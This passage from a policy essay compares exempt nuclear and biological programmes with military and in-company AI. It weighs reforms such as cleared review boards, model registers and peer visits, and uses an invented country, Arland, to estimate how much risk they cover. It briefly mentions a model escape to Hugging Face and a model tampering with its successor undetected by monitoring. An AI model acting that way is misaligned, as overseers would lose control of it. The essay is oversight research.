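Nuclear security, unlike AI, has a published estimate of how much lies outside the international rules. Lugar and Bieniawski's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* estimated that about 83% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material belonged to the military category. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published the report shortly before an international summit in March 2016. International security standards and confidence-building arrangements applied almost entirely to the other 17%, which left about 1,500 of the world's just over 1,800 tonnes outside them.

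The figure is a decade old, so it should not be used for today's stocks. It also depends on what is counted. NTI counted both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which put the civilian share at 17%. For the uranium alone, the civilian share was at most 3% and the military share 97–98%, according to US Department of Energy figures in The Intercept's *Obama’s Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World’s Bomb-Ready Uranium*. Both were reasonable measures of the same gap. An estimate for AI would also vary depending on whether it counted models, chips, users or hours of work.

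Tonnes of bomb material are a better proxy for nuclear risk than chips are for AI risk, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without the material and a given amount makes a limited number of bombs. But the NTI report argues that terrorists would look for the least protected store, whatever its label, so 83% of the material does not necessarily carry 83% of the danger. A few kilograms in a university reactor with one guard could be more dangerous than several tonnes in a well-defended bunker.

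But military stores are not always well defended. In 2012 three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee, and guards took half an hour to arrest them. In 1994 German police caught smugglers at Munich airport with nearly 400 grams of a plutonium and uranium mixture, which the police believed was of military origin. The Intercept cites both incidents as evidence that the summits were neglecting the larger part of the problem.

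A civilian review would have reached only a small fraction of the world's bomb material, because states held most of it, having made it for weapons. Such a review could probably reach a much larger fraction of frontier AI, because companies own most AI chips and train the leading models. The regulator would need powers over what companies do in private.

### Are exempt programmes more dangerous?

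The example assumes that military activities create 20 of the 100 points of risk. That figure would be too low if programmes outside civilian law were more dangerous for their size than civilian ones. People who suspect this can point to two Soviet accidents. In the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant, which made plutonium for weapons. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people.

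The obvious counterexample is Chernobyl, a civil power station where a reactor exploded in 1986 and released far more radioactive material than the tank at Mayak. But it is not a purely civilian example, because the reactor's design was derived from military reactors that made plutonium.

Three accidents are not enough to show whether secret or civil nuclear work carries more risk per unit of activity. That comparison requires dividing the number of accidents by a measure of activity, such as years of reactor operation or tonnes of waste, and the records are least complete for the secret side. The three are also famous because they were so bad, and all of them happened in one country that supervised its civil industry poorly.

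They are better evidence about q. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Mayak explosion until 1989, 32 years later. Officials blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The authorities also tried to keep Chernobyl quiet, but detectors at a Swedish power plant picked up the radiation and Moscow announced the accident within three days. Secrecy did not obviously make the two military accidents more likely, but it greatly delayed outsiders in learning from them. An accident with a model on a classified network would emit nothing that a foreign detector could pick up.

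Military use of AI could be more or less risky than civilian use. Rivalry between armed forces may encourage them to take risks, and a model with access to weapons can do more damage than a customer-service agent. But classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, which would make an escape like the one to Hugging Face harder, and their users have been through security checks. If military use were twice as risky as the example assumes, the effective share would fall by about 5 points. Moving 20 points of risk from public to internal deployment would lower it by 11 points.

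### Whether civilian AI is in the lead

The case for starting with civilian regulators rests partly on the civilian sector's apparent lead in AI. Nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes, but private companies produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge AI models in 2022, and Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the civilian sector. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, March 2024), a set of slides on the same proposal, still listed the apparent civilian lead as the first reason for the approach.

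The evidence since then mostly supports this. The Pentagon has largely replaced its own models with commercial ones, no state is known to have trained a frontier model in secret, and five American companies own most of the chips. If risk broadly follows capability, companies probably still account for most of the risk.

Even if civilian AI creates most of the risk, a review of civilian regulators might not cover most of it, because a company can lead the field with a model that no regulator may ask about. The proposal defines civilian AI by who built it, so every row of the Arland example except state-built models is civilian. In that example, civilian AI would create 95% of the risk, but only 63% would fall within the regulator's powers, and the regulator would learn enough to act on about 35%.

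#### The reply from internal deployment

Internal deployment is a stronger objection to peer review now than it was in 2023. Mills's sources describe the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Frontier AI is civilian, but customers and outside researchers are increasingly unable to examine it.

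AI's part in research adds to the risk that a review would miss. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Barring a deliberate slowdown, these forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers with no AI. If they are right, much of the most consequential work in AI will soon take place under the rules for internal use.

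This and Naam's figures could both be true. Models inside the companies complete much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume, but thousands of agents doing short tasks could still speed up research a great deal. The disagreement is mainly about how soon the models will manage without people to divide up the work.

Patel goes further and argues that the most dangerous place to use a model is the data centre where it builds its successor. Patel reasons that if a company doesn't trust its monitoring enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust the same monitoring to catch that model tampering with the next one. This is persuasive for loss of control but less so for misuse, because a company might withhold a model only for fear that strangers would use it to design a pathogen. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted the general point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't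 make it safe".

Someone who agrees with Patel would assign more than 40 points to internal deployment. A sceptic could answer that public models have hundreds of millions of users, some of them malicious, while internal models have a few thousand users whom the company can identify. The 20-point shift in the example is roughly the difference between an even split and Patel's view.

#### The reply from state takeover

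The other objection is that the civilian lead might not last. Trager and colleagues qualified their claim about it with "at least for now". A government that came to see frontier AI as decisive for its security could nationalise a developer, or direct its work without buying it. In 2026 the American government moved some way towards directing developers when Pete Hegseth suggested using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, and when the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. These steps fell short of a takeover and don't show that one is likely.

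A takeover would still lower both shares more than any other change considered so far. If Arland's government took control of its largest developer, 15 points of risk might move from public deployment to state-built models, and another 15 from internal deployment. The coverage share would then fall from 63% to 40.5%, and the effective share from 34.6% to 21.9%, even if the engineers, computers and models stayed the same.

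The loss might be smaller if the government kept selling the company's public products, because the regulator could keep its powers over those, but the regulator would still lose the quarterly summaries. Under the proposal's definition, the new models would also stop being civilian on the day the state took charge. Arland's international certificate could therefore remain valid even though the review no longer covered the country's most capable system.

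## Ways to bring exempt programmes under some form of review

Governments have at least six ways to bring more of this hidden work under review. The table lists them roughly in order of how much outsiders would see.

| Option | What it reveals | To whom | Main cost | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of exclusions | Which activities the regulator has no power over, and why | Everyone | Some embarrassment | Neither directly, but readers learn how big both are |
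| A review of defence oversight bodies | Rules, staffing and independence | Foreign reviewers, then the public in summary | A little secrecy, some sovereignty | Military |
| Domestic reviewers with security clearance | Systems, records and accidents | A small national body; the public sees edited findings | The ministry loses some control | Military |
| Visits by invitation | One site that the host chooses | Invited foreign experts | Moderate, since the host can refuse any request | A small part of the military gap |
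| Reviews among allies | Possibly classified procedures and test results | Allied officials | Secrets shared with a few states | Military, for members of the alliance |
| Registers of internal models, with access by law | Unreleased models, their permissions and test records | The regulator and the evaluators it appoints | Exposure of trade secrets | Internal deployment |

### A list of what the regulator cannot reach

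The easiest option is a stricter version of the nuclear reviewers' rule on exclusions. Before a visit, the host would list every kind of frontier AI activity outside its regulator's powers, cite the law that excludes it and name whoever oversees it instead. Arland's first list would have shown that the defence ministry checked its own models and, probably more surprising to voters, that nobody checked the models companies kept in-house.

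Governments might fill in such lists carelessly or leave things out, and there is some evidence for this concern from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no system for verifying that states comply. Its members are instead asked to submit forms each year about their laboratories, defence research and laws. Only 54% did so in 2023, according to *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Some of the forms were incomplete, and the convention's small support unit has no mandate to assess them.

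But even an unverified form gives outsiders something to check if it is specific. *Increasing transparency in biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) describes Germany's 2016 form, which named five biodefence facilities and gave their locations, laboratory floor areas and recent publications. When foreign experts visited one of the five that summer, they could check whether the building matched the form. A line reading "defence AI is exempt" would give reviewers nothing to check. A better entry would state how many people oversee the exempt systems, whom they report to and when someone outside the programme last tested one. These details would not reveal to an enemy what the systems can do. If the host declined to provide them, the reviewers could say so in their summary.

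### Reviewing the defence side's own overseers

Foreign experts could also review the bodies that supervise military AI without seeing any of the AI itself. A similar approach has been proposed for nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. *Improving the security of all nuclear materials* (Fitzpatrick, Sokova and colleagues, 2016), a report commissioned by the Swiss government, suggested that the IAEA could advise states on whether their military security regulations meet its standards, as it already does for civil ones. The report pointed out that a peer review need not involve inspecting secret facilities. Reviewers could compare how countries vet their staff, for example, or a state could delegate the task to a "trusted agent".

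In the United States, a team reviewing military AI might start with the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It could ask how many of the office's 46 remaining staff understand language models, how many models they tested last year and whether they have ever delayed one. In Britain, the team could ask how many parts of the defence ministry have appointed the senior officer for AI that the 2024 directive requires, and what those officers have done since.

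Defence ministries would object that the answers expose weaknesses. An enemy who learned that an army had four people testing all its models could guess that many had barely been tested. The worry is reasonable, but the Pentagon itself announced the cut to 46 staff, and reviewers could put more sensitive details in a confidential annex. Secrecy also protects bad practice. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite break-ins and thefts at military nuclear sites as a reason not to accept the "solemn word" of officials that security is good enough.

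The objection that a review could help an enemy is much stronger for test results than for procedures. An enemy who learns that an army has too few testers still has to find a flaw they missed. A report that described the flaw would make that search unnecessary, and the flaw might exist in every copy of the model. A review of oversight bodies should therefore leave out test results, even though it then can't show whether the ministry's models are safe.

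### Domestic reviewers with security clearance

A state that won't show its systems to foreigners can let some of its own citizens review them. The United States has tried this at its nuclear weapons plants since the late 1980s, and there are lessons in both its successes and its failures.

#### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Department of Energy runs the plants that make and maintain American warheads and regulates the plants' safety. The law describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a department official). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to give the secretary independent advice. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had shaken public trust, and the weapons plants had long put production ahead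 of safety. By choosing an outside body, Congress may have been acknowledging that internal overseers trade safety against production, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites. It bases technical staff, including resident inspectors, at five of the sites and publishes their weekly reports online. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*, but it cannot make rules or impose penalties. Its influence comes from publicity. It publishes its recommendations, the energy secretary has to answer them in writing, and it reports unresolved problems to Congress every year.

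Its findings can be specific. In January 2024 the board reported that Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had not analysed some accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle crashing off a cliff. The designers of a plutonium plant planned for South Carolina had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation. The board noted that other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption and asked the department for a written explanation.

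Publishing those findings revealed no weapon designs. A similar board for military AI could look for the same kind of mistake. For example, a ministry might assume that an officer will notice when a model recommends the wrong target. Reviewers with clearance could check whether anyone had tested that assumption and publish the answer without naming the system.

But vacancies have recently weakened the board. The president nominates its five members, and it needs three for a quorum. It fell to two members in January 2025 and to one that October, when the acting chairman's term ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The acting chairman had delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to require reports from the department, but GAO warned that the board's authority would still be limited with one member. A government can therefore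 weaken such a body by leaving its seats empty, without changing the law.

The remaining member, Patricia Lee, told Congress in July 2026 that the department had explicitly denied eight requests for access in six months. Some of the denials withdrew access that the board's staff had held for years. As recently as January, the board had reported no formal denials. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that the denials kept the board from completing a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The testers help keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosives. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reports that the department had also refused the board access to operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work.

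All this happened even though the law entitles the board to unfettered access, and four years after the board and the department had signed an agreement meant to settle such disputes. A board for military AI would need a quick way to enforce its rights, perhaps through a judge with security clearance. It would also help if members could stay until their successors arrived, which a 2019 law prevents in most cases at the nuclear board.

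Peer review could also be useful here. Foreign experts would never get into Pantex, but they could ask how many of the board's seats were empty and how many of its requests the department had refused, both of which are public. A government that claimed its military AI was under independent review would find similar questions hard to avoid.

#### Britain's merger of two regulators

Britain plans to move its defence nuclear regulator into the civil one. The prime minister had asked a taskforce led by Fingleton to speed up nuclear projects without making them less safe. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), found that as many as six regulators could oversee a single defence project. It proposed merging the Ministry of Defence's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator with the civil Office for Nuclear Regulation, with a "defence enclave" within the merged body. Defence inspectors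 could then draw on the civil regulator's specialists in subjects such as earthquakes, reactor physics and digital controls.

The taskforce wanted to leave the special powers of the defence regulator, DNSR, almost untouched. DNSR would still regulate submarine reactors in service without interference from civil law. The ministry's rules would still govern requests for its information, and the defence secretary could still set separate policy where necessary. The taskforce also proposed a new commission to settle disputes between nuclear regulators, but it would have no say over the operation of naval reactors or nuclear weapons.

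The UK government accepted the merger in March 2026 and promised to protect national security and Britain's international agreements. The first stage was due by autumn 2026, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

The merger changes who employs the inspectors more than what they may do, but it would still affect a foreign review. An IAEA team that examined ONR's training and management would learn something about the people who regulate submarines, whereas the 2019 team learned nothing about them. But a favourable report on ONR could also seem to cover the defence enclave, even if the team had never spoken to anyone in it.

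This arrangement suits AI better than it suits reactors, because armed forces and the public often use versions of the same AI model. If staff with security clearance at a civilian AI regulator also tested the military version, they could see what the armed forces had changed and repeat only the tests those changes affected. If the civilian and military regulators were separate, each might assume that the other had done the testing.

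### Visits by invitation

Some states might let foreigners see part of a military programme if the states could choose which part. NTI has argued for something like this in nuclear security. The study group behind Lugar and Bieniawski's report included former military and security officials from China, Pakistan and Russia as well as from the United States, Britain and France. The group wanted governments to build confidence in the security of military material while protecting sensitive information.

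NTI's discussion paper *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials* asks states to protect military material at least as well as comparable civilian material. It also points out that military material exists in many forms and places, not all of them sensitive. The same is true of military AI. A visitor who saw the test records of an army model that orders spare parts would learn little of use in a war. A government could voluntarily apply civilian rules to such models and invite foreigners to check, while keeping its targeting software secret.

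#### The visit to a German military laboratory

Biologists have already tested peer review at military sites. France proposed it under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2011, partly because it had worked for the FATF, the international body that combats money laundering. Espona counts six exercises between 2013 and 2022, two of which covered military research on defence against biological weapons.

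In August 2016 Germany opened the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, its armed forces' main laboratory for medical defence against germs, to representatives of 20 states, including Algeria, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Ten of the representatives inspected the laboratory, and the other ten monitored the exercise. Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, attended as an independent observer.

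The rules were fairly generous. Visitors could look at rooms and equipment, question staff and read documents classified up to "restricted". They could glance at laboratory notebooks but not copy them. They couldn't bring cameras, but they could ask their escorts to take photographs. If the staff refused a request, they had to explain why and offer an alternative. Two visitors entered the high-containment laboratory.

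The visitors concluded that the institute's size, equipment and stocks matched its stated purpose. One senior scientist led projects while also being in charge of both safety and security, which the visitors considered a possible conflict of interest. They asked for a safety incident report and never received it, though they assumed this was an oversight. The leader of one team declined to write that the institute was in "full compliance", because the visitors had not seen everything.

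Germany wanted to show that a military site could be more open without harming its security, and nothing Lentzos describes suggests otherwise. This is decent evidence against the claim that any foreign visit exposes vulnerabilities. But the institute publishes much of its research and hosts an international conference every other year, so it had fewer secrets to protect than a unit that breaks into foreign computers.

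#### The charge of false reassurance

Several governments think such visits do more harm than good. Iran has said that they may create "a false sense of assurance", and Russia complained in a diplomatic note that one exercise had produced "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". Neither country is neutral, but the criticism is reasonable because the host chooses the site, sets the limits and usually picks the guests. Germany, for example, had declared five facilities and opened one. An army with a dangerous AI project could show foreign visitors only its spare-parts model and then publicise their approval.

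A report on a partial visit gives false reassurance if its writers claim too much, and they can control what they claim. The team leader in Munich avoided this by refusing to certify full compliance. A partial visit should also be compared with the alternative, which for the institute was probably no visit at all, because states have failed for decades to agree on verification for biological weapons.

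That answer fails if governments use partial visits as an excuse to avoid stronger checks. China insists that voluntary measures should not hinder a binding agreement on verification. Espona also finds it unclear whether the exercises have had lasting effects, and suggests standard templates so that hosts can't redesign the format each time. For AI, a template could let the visitors choose which declared programme to see and tell the host only a few days in advance. A government that wanted to show off one well-run programme would then have to keep all its declared programmes in order.

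Visitors to a military AI programme would learn less by looking around than visitors to a laboratory, because a row of servers does not show what a model does. They would need to see the model's permissions, test records and error log, and talk to the people who use it. Lentzos argues that visits to biological facilities are mostly about judging intentions, since the same germs can serve defence or attack. In that respect, they are a closer precedent for AI than counting warheads.

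### Reviews among allies

Allies could go further because they already share secrets. In 2015, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands conducted the other biological review that covered military research. Officials from their defence, health and foreign ministries assessed one another's annual forms in writing. They then met to resolve unclear points and visited five facilities, including part of Belgium's defence laboratory, to check whether the forms were accurate.

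The officials agreed that biosafety standards were adequate in all three countries, but found some differences in how each country protected dangerous germs from theft. No other country took part, and the written assessments were not made public. The officials could therefore be frank with one another, but nobody else could check their findings.

Two existing groups could host similar reviews of military AI. NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in defence in 2021 and set up a review board the following year to help put them into practice. The bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have a council where they compare methods. Either group could ask members how they test a new model before it goes onto a classified network, and perhaps see the results.

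Allies have weaknesses as reviewers. Many of them buy models from the same few American companies, so they may all miss the same fault. A small country that depends on American intelligence might be reluctant to criticise how the Pentagon uses AI. Allies also don't share secrets freely, and Fingleton's taskforce was careful to keep information critical to allies' defence away from civil regulators. A British review of an American model might need the US government's permission before it could share its findings with Canada.

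Rivals would have little reason to believe a favourable result from a review among allies. The allies could at least publish the date of each review, its scope and the number of serious problems still unresolved. That would give China or Russia no detail to exploit, but it would let each country's parliament ask why a problem had lasted three years.

### What governments have promised about military AI

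Governments have so far produced more statements about military AI than reviews of it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Voice of America, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (*The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke, December 2026).

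None of these statements provides for checking, and it is hard to see what an inspector would check. An officer who studies each target for an hour and one who approves a list of 200 targets with a single click are both involved in the decision. The two governments would have to say how much time, information and freedom to refuse the officer must have before anyone could verify the promise.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more useful to a reviewer. More than 50 states have endorsed its measures, which include putting senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, testing systems throughout their working lives and making sure people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A foreign team could turn each measure into questions for a defence ministry. But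 the declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspection or peer review. The same is true of the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed in Seoul in 2024.

The Manchester Compact, the agreement on human control of AI that the Prime Minister's Office wants from Britain's G20 presidency, would go a little further. It would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks as well as human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It is the only one of these initiatives that mentions independent checks, but it is still a proposal.

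To close any of the military gap, the compact's members would have to state that its checks apply to armed forces. Most AI laws exempt military uses, so governments will probably assume the compact does too unless it says otherwise. Members would also have to agree on who does the checking. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20 and are unlikely to admit one another's inspectors. They might accept a duty to appoint their own security-cleared reviewers and to publish how often those reviewers were refused access.

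### Registers and legal access for companies' internal models

Parliaments have more power over companies than foreign reviewers have over armies. A parliament could start by requiring companies to register their internal models. New York's list of developers does not include these models.

A useful entry would give the date staff first used the model for real work, the model it was developed from, the safeguards removed and the results of its latest tests. It would also list the model's permissions, which may matter most. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal system is hard to treat as a single product, because one model may call on others, rewrite code they depend on and start training runs that change them. Checking each model separately could miss the risk the models create together.

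A law could base registration on a model's permissions, which would avoid having to decide whether the company uses the model "extensively". The company would have to register any model, or group of connected models, that can start training runs, change the company's security settings or reach the internet unsupervised. It already has to record such permissions in its own systems, so updating the register every week should take little extra work.

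The main drawback of such a register is that it would attract thieves. The regulator could reduce this risk by holding only a short entry for each model and leaving the detailed records on the company's premises, where officials could inspect them.

Someone also has to check the entries against what is running on the company's computers. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to it. A law could instead let the regulator appoint evaluators and settle disputes over what they may publish, and give the evaluators the right to read monitoring logs. Other industries accept similar scrutiny before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper cite drug companies, which must submit detailed trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before they start testing.

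The trouble at the DNFSB shows that a right of access can fail, but an AI regulator would be in a stronger position. The board has to argue with a department of its own government and cannot punish it, whereas an AI regulator could fine a company every day until it granted access.

Foreign reviewers could ask the regulator, without seeing the register themselves, how often it had compared the register with the companies' logs and how many unlisted models it had found. If it had found none after two years, they might ask whether it had looked for any.

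#### What the reforms would add in Arland

The invented figures for Arland give a rough idea of how much each reform might add. The table assumes that a cleared domestic board covers all military use and has a 50% chance of learning enough to act. It counts the board as part of the reviewed regime. It also assumes that a register and legal access make the regulator as well informed about internal models as about public ones.

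| Reform | Coverage share | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 34.6% |
| Cleared board for military use | 80% | 44% |
| Register and legal access for internal models | 83% | 56.6% |
| Both | 100% | 66% |

The company reform adds more than twice as much to the effective share as the military reform, mainly because internal deployment accounts for 40 points of risk in the example and military use for 20. If the military share were far larger, the military reform would add more. Even with both reforms and complete legal coverage, overseers would miss about a third of the risk.

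### Would stricter rules drive work into exempt programmes?

A company that disliked the register might move its most sensitive research into a defence contract, where the register did not apply. A ministry might avoid the cleared board by handing a project to an intelligence agency that the board could not enter. If enough work moved, the reforms could leave overseers knowing less than before.

In the Arland example, the regulator is likely to learn enough about 70% of internal risk once the register is in place, and the reform raises the effective share by 22 points. If work then moved into state programmes that nobody outside can see, each point of internal risk that moved would reduce that gain by 0.7 points. About 31 of the 40 internal points would have to move before the effective share fell back to where it started (22 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 31).

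The threshold is lower if secrecy also makes the work more dangerous. If each point of risk doubled when it moved, total risk would grow, and the effective share would fall back to 34.6% once about 21 points had moved. This figure comes from solving (56.6 − 0.7*x*) ÷ (100 + *x*) = 0.346 for *x*, the number of points that move.

Either figure is a large part of internal deployment, and companies have good reasons to keep most of that work outside classified programmes. They want to sell their models, and classified work needs vetted staff and slower procedures. Under the EU's AI Act, a defence contract does not exempt a model that the company also sells to the public. Companies therefore seem unlikely to move enough work into exempt programmes to cancel the whole benefit of review.

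But 21 points of risk might come from one system that designs its successors, rather than from half of a company's models. That is the system a company would most want to hide. A government might welcome it too, if officials thought it would give them an advantage over a rival.

Parliament could require a final register entry whenever a model, or a copy of it, passed to an exempt programme. The entry would give the date and the receiving body, and the company would have to send the model's test records to the cleared board. The regulator would lose its powers over the model, but somebody outside the programme would still know that it existed. Foreign reviewers could ask for the number of transfers each year and follow up on any sudden rise.
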